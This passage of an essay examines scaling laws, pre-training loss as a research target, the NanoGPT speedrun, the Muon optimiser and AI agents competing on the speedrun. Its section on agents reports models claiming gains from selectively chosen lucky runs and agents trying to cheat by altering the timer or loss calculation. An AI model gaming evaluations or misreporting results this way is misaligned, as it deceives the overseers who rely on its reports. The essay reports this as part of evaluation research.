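The extension in step 4 matters because curves can cross. Suppose a change cuts the loss above the floor by 5 percent in the smallest runs, but the exponent for computation falls from 0.18 to 0.17. The new method stays ahead until the budget is about 170 times larger and falls behind after that. At 10,000 times the budget, its loss above the floor is about 4 percent higher than the old method's. (These figures are invented.)

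Tuning takes up much of the effort. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no scaling law. One appeared at 64 combinations and became accurate at 256. They then used small models to decide where a transformer's normalisation layers should go, a question that had taken the field years to settle. Putting them before each block's main computation worked better as the models grew.

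As that experiment shows, a team can use the procedure to find the better arrangement and adopt it without knowing why it is better or why the curve has its shape. The team can also follow the five steps for years without asking whether the chosen text is the right thing to predict, or whether a change has side effects that the loss doesn't measure. Ideas that would help only in large models, or only after years of refinement, will usually fail at step 4.

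A forum essay, *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, makes two of these complaints. The first is that a model trained to predict every recorded game of chess has to learn how bad players move as well as how good ones do, because learning either lowers the loss. The second is that researchers report a new method as a failure if it can't beat the conventional one at predicting the next token. The essay also forecast that language models would keep failing on novel, difficult problems. That forecast has proved wrong, but the second complaint doesn't depend on it.

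### Whether a fitted curve explains anything

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of their formulas. They compared the formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Physicists later derived that law from the motion of molecules, and the team hoped somebody would find a similar derivation for their formulas. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear, and theorists who try to derive the exponents disagree about the mechanism.

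Because Kaplan and colleagues had fitted curves but no explanation for them, they could not tell a fact about language from a side effect of their training schedule. They noticed that two of their formulas would eventually contradict each other. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, one formula predicted a lower loss than the other said was possible with that much data. They conjectured that the crossing point, at about 1.7 nats, might mark the limit of what a model can learn from text. But the contradiction arose because their recipe increased the data so slowly, and Hoffmann's team later overturned that recipe.

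The mistake in the Chinchilla fit raises a similar problem. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that theorists trying to explain scaling had taken an interest in the published constants. The corrected exponent for data is 0.37, up from 0.28, so a theory that reproduced the old value exactly would have matched an error caused by a badly configured fitting program.

Even the form of the equation is unsettled. In the Chinchilla formula, the terms for model size and data are added together, whereas in Kaplan's they interact. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both. On one large collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in loss and the new formula for 99.8 percent. But when the formulas were used to predict the loss of models larger than those they were fitted to, the new formula's errors were about a third the size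 of Chinchilla's.

Scaling laws are still a scientific achievement. They yielded risky numerical predictions, and Chinchilla was a successful test of one. A laboratory with a good fit has learned something true about its models, but it doesn't know when the curve will stop holding. Knowing the mechanism behind the curve would help to establish that.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on scale, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, appeared in 2019, before the formulas. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people think about chess. Sutton gives similar examples from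 Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge usually helps at first, and researchers enjoy doing it.

Sutton was warning against building human knowledge of chess or phonetics into programs, though his argument can sound like advice to give up on understanding. Someone could agree with him completely and still want to know why large networks learn what they do.

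The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people had put plenty of knowledge into the winning systems. The designers of the image-recognition networks of the 2010s built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. On this view, people were still applying their ingenuity, but to designing the network rather than to the task itself. Sutton's supporters can answer that transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images, have since done very well at vision too.

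Another objection is that making a network bigger is much harder than it sounds. The numbers passing through dozens of layers, and the gradients passing back through them during training, must not grow too large or shrink to almost nothing. Training has to stay stable for weeks, and the text has to be varied enough that the model still has something to learn. Before engineers solved these problems, a researcher who tried a bigger network often got a worse one, which helps explain why nobody found today's scaling laws in the 1990s. Lourie and colleagues give a recent example in which poor tuning led many researchers to conclude, wrongly, that scaling laws are unreliable in small models. They also cite work tracing the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 advice to details such as which parameters to count and how gradually to raise the learning rate at the start of training.

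Some of the necessary inventions came from people who had worked out why training failed. Sepp Hochreiter analysed vanishing gradients in 1991, and the 1997 LSTM was designed to prevent them. But batch normalisation worked even though its original explanation was probably wrong. The history of scaling therefore partly supports both sides, and it doesn't show that computation alone was enough.

### When a lower loss means a better model

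Pre-training loss is useful to a laboratory only if models with a lower loss are also better at things people want, such as answering questions or writing code.

There is good evidence that models with lower pre-training loss usually do better on other tasks too. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters, some on fresh text and others on repeated or paraphrased text, and found that improvements in held-out loss carried over to benchmark scores across these ways of training. Lourie and colleagues build their method on a similar result by other researchers, who found that models with the same loss have the same abilities even if their designs differ, as long as the training data is the same.

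Loss is also much less noisy than accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that small models' scores on individual tasks jump around from one checkpoint to the next. Where a smoother measure of task performance showed a clear trend, the best batch size by that measure was nearly the same as the best by held-out loss. A team testing hundreds of small changes needs precision that benchmarks can't provide.

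The proviso about data matters, however, because better training text is one of the main ways to improve a model. A model trained mostly on mathematics may be more useful even though it predicts gossip badly. Individual abilities can also improve erratically when the average improves smoothly. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve reliably with scale.

A model with lower loss can be less accurate, because loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose two models each make ten predictions, choosing between two possible tokens each time. The first always gives the right token a probability of 0.6, so its top guess is right every time and its average loss is 0.51. The second gives the right token 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once, so it makes one mistake, but its average loss is only 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković,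 Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off and shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

### Equal loss, different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for models that had the same loss but had learned different things. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text, so they generated artificial text from a random grammar, for which they could calculate a minimum of 3.196 nats. Their models learned to fill in a missing token instead of predicting the next one.

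They trained one network with 235 million parameters in the ordinary way, and another of the same design with an extra objective meant to make it worse at later tasks without raising its loss. They also considered a lookup table that stores the exact probability of every missing token and has no other internal representation. To compare the three, they trained a simple classifier on each one's internal numbers to identify hidden parts of the grammar.

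| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. The ordinary network evidently learned something about the grammar that wasn't strictly necessary for its predictions.

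The team traced the difference to flatness. A model is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters hardly raise the loss, and in a sharp region if they raise it a lot. By their measure, the spoiled network was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary one. They proved that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training keeps moving towards flatter regions even after the loss has stopped falling. In their experiments, accuracy on the later tasks also kept rising during that period. A researcher who watched only the loss would have seen no progress and might have ended the run.

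These results show that models with similar losses can differ greatly, but not that they often do. The text was artificial, the losses were almost as low as possible, and one of the networks had been sabotaged. Two later studies found milder mismatches between loss and performance in models that had not been sabotaged. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. A lower loss usually went with better performance after further training, but the setting with the lowest loss did not always perform best, and some models with similar losses performed differently. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), very small models had clearly different perplexities, but after further training they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on a standard set of language tasks, and their ranking by score differed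 from their ranking by perplexity.

### Longer training and harder fine-tuning

Pre-training loss can also fail to show how well a model will respond to further training. Before releasing a model, laboratories usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

Companies also now train small models for far longer than the Chinchilla advice suggests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use will pay for extra training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

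In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that more pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always helped. After fine-tuning, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. It did no better than a version trained on half as much text.

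The saved versions came from a single run, so their learning rates differed too. To rule out learning rate as the cause, the team trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Eventually this increase outweighed the benefit of more training, so the loss after adding noise first fell and then rose with longer training.

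The team's theory, which covers only a very simple linear network, suggests why. Such a network learns the strong patterns in its data first and the weak ones later. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s², but noise can then disturb that pattern, which raises the loss by about k × s, where k depends on the amount of noise. If k is 0.1, learning a pattern of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and raises it by 0.05. Learning a later pattern of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.0025 but raises it by 0.005, so the loss goes up overall.

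It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Springer and colleagues saw no harm in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the harm in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. The larger model may not be susceptible, or it may not have been trained for long enough. Fine-tuning with smaller steps reduces the damage, though the model may then learn less.

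Two studies from 2026 connect the problem to flatness. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that lowering the learning rate during pre-training moves a model into a sharper region, where fine-tuning makes it forget more. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation:

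forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the parameters move)² × curvature

Curvature here means how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction fine-tuning moves the parameters. If the formula is right, models with lower curvature should forget less, even when their loss before fine-tuning is no lower.

The team tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. In models with 60 million parameters, the method left the pre-training loss about the same or slightly worse. But when the team fine-tuned the models on computer code, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1 nats, compared with 0.5 without the method. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pre-training loss. In a model with a billion parameters, using the method only in a late stage of training reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning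 on mathematics.

Ordinary settings had a similar effect. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20 percent of the run gave the lowest pre-training loss, but lowering it over only the last 5 percent, the shortest period the team tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning. A laboratory that kept only changes that lowered pre-training loss would have chosen 20 percent. It could correct this by scoring models after fine-tuning, which would still be a well-scoped objective but would take more compute to measure. Watts and colleagues had a reason to check how these settings affected fine-tuned models because their explanation of forgetting predicted which settings would help.

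## The race to a fixed loss: what the NanoGPT speedrun has rewarded since 2024

Laboratories seldom publish the small changes they test to lower the loss, and they publish the failed ones even less often. The best public substitute is the NanoGPT speedrun, where every record comes with its code and a description of what changed. Anyone can examine the records to see how much of the progress depended on knowing why networks learn.

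The contest began with a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote to retrain the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That version has 124 million parameters, and in May 2024 retraining it took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Keller Jordan, who set up the contest, invited people to do it faster. Entrants train a small model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss on held-out FineWeb text falls to 3.28. The shortest time on eight H100s wins. The target matches Karpathy's result, according to a copy of the contest's front page at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

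Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7* lists the three rules of late 2024. Entrants could not change the data, except for how much of it the model saw at each step. They could use at most 124 million active parameters per token, and they had to reach the target. Otherwise, Jordan told them to "go crazy". By November 2024, they had a run that took 7.8 minutes, about a sixth of the original time, and used 1.7 billion tokens instead of 10 billion.

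Faster code explains little of the progress. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that everything other than doing less arithmetic made training only about 1.1 times faster between 2024 and 2026, partly because Karpathy's program already ran on highly optimised software. Entrants mostly cut training time by getting the model to learn with less computation, which is the kind of improvement a theory of learning ought to explain.

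### Grading 77 records

In April 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a grading of all 77 records that 36 contributors had set in the contest by March 2026. One of its researchers did the grading with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code. The records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Each record got a grade for depth. Installing a newer version of the PyTorch library was shallow, as was lowering one setting from 30 to 15. Moderate ideas, such as changing the batch size in three stages during training, took some expertise. Deep ideas were novel or applied something from another area in a way that wasn't obvious, and breakthroughs were new research that other people then adopted widely. Each record also got a grade for origin. It was imported if the entrant took the technique directly from a paper or library, adapted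 if the entrant changed the technique substantially, and invented if the core idea arose in the speedrun.

| Group of records | Combined speedup | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow and moderate | 21× | 89% |
| Deep and breakthrough | 1.5× | 11% |
| Imported | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6× | 14% |

The shares use logarithms because speedups multiply. The shallow and moderate ideas together made training 21 times faster, and the deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the share of the shallow and moderate ideas is ln 21/ln 31 = 3.04/3.43, or 89 percent. Counting the minutes saved would give too much weight to early records, which had more minutes to save. The first improvement, from 45 minutes to 31.4, accounts for 31 percent of all the minutes saved by March 2026 but only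 10 percent of the progress measured in logarithms.

At face value, this is strong support for the weak version of the claim about targets. A contest that rewards only speed got nearly nine tenths of its progress from ideas that a competent engineer could have picked up elsewhere or found by tuning. One record, for example, cut training time by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming the part of a transformer that looks back at earlier tokens, which made training 30 percent faster. But METR points out that the tool is sophisticated, and somebody had to invent it. The large share of imported ideas shows that research took place outside the speedrun, not that the speedrun could have managed without it.

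Inventions also became more common over time. METR counts just one among the first 20 records, up to January 2025, when entrants were catching up with published research. Once they had caught up, they began to invent more, and a third of the later records are inventions. If chasing a number simply crowded out new ideas, one would expect inventions to become rarer. The later inventions were mostly small, though. Two of the deepest are Paired Head Attention, which cut the time by about 3 percent, and Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the network extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens and cut the time by about 5 percent.

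The grades are one person's judgement, and nobody else has graded the same records independently. The records omit every idea that failed. METR also warns that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one with 100 billion or more, and Jordan agrees that some of the tricks probably won't.

A less obvious problem is that the grading credits each record separately, although some records depend on others. The one breakthrough, an optimiser called Muon, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a 1.26-fold speedup. Soon afterwards, one record improved Muon (24.9 to 22.3 minutes) and another spread Muon's extra computation across the GPUs (15.2 to 13.1). Multiplied together, the three speedups come to 1.63-fold. If the two follow-ups count as shallow or moderate, part of the 89 percent depends on a breakthrough.

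### From 39.9 seconds to 6.7

The 89 percent figure also covers only the period up to March 2026, and the contest continued after that. By October the record was 39.9 seconds. On 28 October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds, a bigger proportional gain than all the records since January 2025 combined.

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Brunborg uses the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

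The idea comes from research showing that networks learn very little from a passage they have seen only a few times. Web text is full of quotations and facts that recur only occasionally. The held-out text, for example, includes bits of *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, meaning it typically gives the right token a probability of 1 to 3 percent. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of 83 to 97 percent. But most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

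The largest recent jump came from reasoning about a known weakness of neural networks, which is what critics of benchmark-chasing ask for. But the method avoids the weakness without fixing it, and a loss of 3.28 no longer means quite what it did in 2024. The original model had to store everything it learned in 124 million parameters. The new one can look things up in a table that covers nearly four times as much text as the original was trained on. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a lookup table had the best possible loss and the worst accuracy on later tasks. The contest gives nobody a reason to test how the hinted network does on such tasks without its table, though the result would be worth knowing.

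The time has fallen from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds, a 403-fold speedup. How much of that progress came from deeper ideas depends heavily on how one grades the hint table. If everything else since March 2026 counts as shallow or moderate, deeper ideas account for 36 percent of the progress if the hint table counts as deep, and about 6 percent if it doesn't.

### What it takes to find an improvement

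In a later study, from July 2026, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors about the hours behind six of their records.

| Record | Change | Hours | Time saved | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Mix a little of the previous token into each token | 25 | 0.7% | 36 |
| 38 | Make Muon's central calculation more accurate | 16 | 0.3% | 53 |
| 43 | Shrink parameters more selectively | 5 | 1.3% | 4 |
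| 46 | Change the batch size during training | 40 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 53 | Predict several tokens at once | 28 | 2.4% | 12 |
| 58 | Paired Head Attention | 28 | 3.1% | 9 |

Record 34 involved the most study of the network's internals. Its contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours studying the held-out text and the behaviour of attention heads, the components that let a transformer use information from earlier tokens. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an essay by a contributor, explains that several heads usually end up only retrieving the previous token, which takes more computation than necessary. The new version passes the previous token forward directly, and the network learns to add about 7 percent of it on average. This is a real but modest finding about how transformers work, and using it saved 0.7 percent. Record 43 was a one-line change from an existing paper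 that took 5 hours and saved nearly twice as much.

Six records are too few to establish a pattern, and record 38, which gained the least speed per hour of work in the table, was also an import. METR therefore had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record. By those estimates, an imported idea takes about 2 hours of work for each 1 percent of speed gained, and an invented one takes about eight times as long. The ratio is rough because the model's estimates matched the contributors' memories only loosely. It also leaves out the time spent by whoever wrote the imported paper. Imports may not save work for the field as a whole, but they save an entrant a lot of it, so entrants have good reason to look for one first.

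The interviews also give real figures to compare with the invented budget from earlier, in which 2 percent of small changes succeeded. Paired Head Attention was the one success among about 30 ideas that its contributor tried over three days at Christmas, a rate of about 3 percent, although a batch that produced a record is not a random sample. METR estimates that each 1 percent improvement took around 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and that this stayed roughly constant while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The invented team was short of GPU time, but the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas.

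The essay advises trying many ideas rather than seeking good ones, which means checking only that an idea is plausible, testing it at once, and leaving the hard thinking until after the result. That thinking can go undone, as it did with a small set of adjustable numbers that weight the network's various connections. Training got noticeably faster with 56 or 72 of them instead of 64. The contributor suspects that this has to do with how the GPUs read memory but doesn't know, and the change stayed in. Yet the same contributor recommends working backwards from the data. Studying how the model could predict the web address stickygooeycreamychewy.com perfectly the second time it appeared led to a better setting for how much preceding text the network uses after training.

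In the comments under the essay, someone asked the contributor about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The contributor hoped to help by gaining a deep technical understanding of AI, and found capabilities work the best way to build it because "the system immediately tells you when your next idea sucks". A critic replied that this is much of the trouble, because alignment has no such signal. They are probably both right, since people do learn from quick feedback, but what they learn about is whatever the feedback measures.

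### Muon

The strongest counterexample to the idea that such contests reward only tinkering is Muon, which Jordan introduced in October 2024. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Adam, the usual choice, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix at a time, a matrix here being the rectangular table of parameters that connects one set of units to another. At each training step it does the following:

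1. Add the new gradient G to a fading sum of earlier gradients, M ← μM + G, where μ is a little below 1. This momentum matrix is less noisy than any single gradient. (The actual code also looks slightly ahead, a refinement known as Nesterov momentum.)
2. Divide the momentum matrix by its overall size and call the result X.
3. Replace X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. This is the Newton-Schulz iteration.
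4. Subtract a small multiple of the final X from the parameters.

A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. In a momentum matrix, a few directions tend to dominate. Each round of the Newton-Schulz iteration keeps the directions the same but changes each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The table shows three singular values through the five rounds.

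| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The strongest direction began 70 times as strong as the weakest and ended 1.6 times as strong. A square matrix whose singular values are all exactly 1 is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects its inputs without stretching them. Muon's result is close to orthogonal, so the network learns from the weak directions about as fast as from the strong ones.

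By design, the values never settle at 1. A steep slope near zero lifts the weak directions in fewer rounds, but it leaves all the values scattered between about 0.68 and 1.13. Jordan's team found by experiment that this scatter hardly matters.

The essential theory came before Muon. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that a simplified form of Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, performs steepest descent in the spectral norm. Suppose the change Δ to a matrix may not stretch any input by more than a factor η. For a small Δ, the loss changes by approximately the sum of the products of matching entries in G and Δ. This sum is lowest when Δ is −ηUVᵀ, which is G with every singular value set to 1, multiplied by −η. Muon approximates this matrix, with momentum in place of the raw gradient. Bernstein and Newhouse had also suggested computing it with Newton-Schulz. A draft from Bernstein prompted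 Jordan's team to try this method, and the team says the standard exact method would have been too slow to be useful.

Jordan's team settled the remaining details by trial and error in their earlier races to train networks on CIFAR-10. Those experiments determined the coefficients, the use of low-precision arithmetic, and the decision to apply momentum before the iteration rather than after it. More theory followed once people were using Muon. Mathematicians proved that it converges under certain assumptions, and a method called Polar Express provided better coefficients for each round. Adopting that method became record 38, which saved 0.3 percent.

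In the speedrun, Muon was about 1.5 times as sample-efficient as Adam and added less than 2 percent to the running time. METR reports that it was later used to train two far larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. There was also early evidence that the contest's other methods would work on larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a standard test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version.

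Muon is strong evidence that a race to a fixed number can make use of theory. Its results in the race showed convincingly that the method in a draft few people had read worked, which a theory paper alone would have struggled to do. But the contest didn't support the work on the theory, which Bernstein and Newhouse would have written anyway. The theory is also incomplete, because it identifies the best step for a given limit on stretching but doesn't explain why that limit is the right one to impose on a language model.

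### AI agents on the same target

A contest with a fixed score and experiments that need little compute suits AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the results, but in 2025 they did poorly at it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, presented at the NeurIPS conference that year, has 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code for one record and has to match the speed of the next. It may also get hints, the most detailed of which resembles a research paper. Even with hints, the best agents recovered less than half of the speed that people had gained.

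Karpathy's autoresearch project of early 2026 did much better on nanochat, a small system for training chatbots. Nanochat's leaderboard is based on the speedrun, as Karpathy explains in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*. Entrants race to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 benchmarks. In autoresearch, an agent edits the training program, runs it, and keeps the changes that lower the loss. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, again a success rate of around 3 percent. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* puts the combined gain at 11 percent, on a system Karpathy had thought was already well tuned. The changes also worked on a network with 24 layers instead of 12, though gu-log notes that this is a small jump in scale.

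By April 2026, four records in the speedrun itself credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR graded all four as shallow or moderate and none as an invention. One agent, Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR thinks the four look much like recent human records, so they don't show that agents' work is shallower than people's.

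METR's July study is an independent check. Its researchers started six models from the March 2026 record, gave each up to $10,000 and five days, and then reran the improvements the agents reported. The gains from the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared because the models had been selecting lucky runs. Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 of about 1 percent. Each 1 percent cost $2,500, more than people would have spent, though METR blames part of the cost on a setup that encouraged wasteful experiments.

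The maintainer of the speedrun then reviewed the agents' ideas and would have accepted about 70 percent of them. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. The rest were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants of its program, largely permutations of a few settings. Some of the rejected ideas were tailored to the target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. In early versions of the task, agents had also tried to cheat outright, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation to where agents could not alter them.

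Intology, an AI company, found something similar with *NanoGPT-Bench*. The agents recovered 9.3 percent of the progress people had made and used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters. Two of the three systems reasoned about new algorithms fairly often but tended to avoid implementing them.

The largest experiments come from the company Prime Intellect, on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants may change only the optimiser, the starting values and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the spring experiment, in which two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The winning recipe relied heavily on methods that people had just made public. Opus found one of these, a variant of Muon, only because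 the staff had to restart it and it then read the latest submissions.

Prime Intellect also tried requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent beat the baseline under that rule. When testing a new optimiser, both agents sometimes failed to retune basic settings such as the learning rate, so a good method could fail because it was running on settings tuned for a competing one. Lotfi and colleagues describe human researchers facing the same obstacle.

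In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covered 153 runs by 18 models, this time without internet access. The runs started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. The strongest model, Fable 5, reached 2,726 in just under nine days. That closed 82 percent of the gap and beat the spring result, with no new human submissions to copy. Nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments, repeating borderline results, removing parts that had stopped helping, and retrying failed ideas after the recipe had changed. In 42 of the runs, agents found that the same program with the same random seed gives slightly different losses, and several used this to make more precise comparisons.

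Some agents did investigate why a method was failing. Kimi K3 got a loss of 4.79 with the SOAP optimiser, compared with about 3.31 with Muon. The agent built a toy problem and found that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, so they did little to reduce the loss. The cause was a running average that went out of date every time SOAP changed its coordinates. Fixing this lowered the loss to 3.57, which was still worse than Muon's, so the agent dropped SOAP, and its correct explanation did not improve its leaderboard result.

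Kimi K3 also tested whether Muon works because its updates are nearly orthogonal. It found new Newton-Schulz coefficients that, in exact arithmetic, bring the singular values within 0.1 percent of 1, where the old ones left them between 0.68 and 1.13. If the explanation is right, this should have helped, but the loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890. That difference of 0.002 nats is not much larger than the chance variation between runs, and Polar Express had earlier gained a little from greater accuracy, so the question remains open. The agent was trying to beat a record and had no reason to do more runs to settle it.

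As of August 2026, agents were not producing deep ideas in this contest. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and its staff could not tell whether the models lack the ability or the speedrun does not require it. METR's grading makes the second explanation plausible, since most human progress also came from ideas that were not deep. The results are also changing fast, and the gap between the best and worst models in August was so wide that a test of one generation is a poor guide to the next. The term "human record" is becoming less exact too, because people now use AI to help with their entries.

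## Sample efficiency as a target, and whether it forces a theory of generalisation

Speedrun entrants race to reach a fixed loss and can use as much text as they like. A contest can also fix the text and reward the lowest loss, which makes sample efficiency the target instead of speed.

One reason to target sample efficiency is that laboratories are running short of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pre-training grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent. After five years at those rates, a laboratory would have about 1,000 times as much computation but only 16 percent more text, and it would need 32 times as much text to follow the Chinchilla advice. The other reason is that people seem to learn from far less text than models do.

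### How far models lag behind people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the leading models train on close to a million times as much data as a person takes in by adulthood. Someone who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by then, while the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion, so a million is near the top of the range. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks models have improved mainly through more and better data. Much of that data comes from specialists paid by laboratories to demonstrate narrow skills, such as tidying up a Word document.

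*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most such comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades finding out how objects and people move. The post cites an experiment in which researchers removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by turning meaningful objects into plain blocks. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish the game with the main cues hidden, compared with less than 2 minutes for the original.

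Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post discusses, replied in the comments that people still learn more efficiently when the comparison is made fair. He argued that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

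Children also receive visual data. By the author's estimate, the retinas of a 12-year-old have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains, which would reverse the gap. Patel and Byrnes both answer that people born blind are just as intelligent. Byrnes adds that the same is true of people who are both deaf and blind, and guesses that they lack more than 99 percent of the usual sensory data. This reply is strong because it shows that the sheer volume of visual data evidently doesn't matter a great deal, though touch and movement still may.

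The post's other main explanation is size. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have parameters, and larger models need less data. Patel objects that size can't reduce the data needed by enough, and the corrected Chinchilla formula supports this. Chinchilla's loss included 0.0815 nats from limited size and 0.0752 from limited data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could rise to 0.157 and it would still match Chinchilla. It would need about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, a sevenfold reduction. Patel, using the original constants, gets about a tenfold reduction. But the formula describes transformers trained in the ordinary way, and a brain or a different training method may follow another curve.

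Evolution might also count as a very long training run. Patel points out that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. But it could hold a good learning rule and a good set of drives, and both sides accept that it probably does.

The million-fold figure is therefore fragile, since it counts only words. A large gap remains after the corrections, and even the author who tried to explain it away ends by listing what AI systems still lack, such as models of the world that they could plan inside. The author expects these to be extensions of familiar methods that use more computation per example, whereas Byrnes expects something quite different.

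### Why this target might be different

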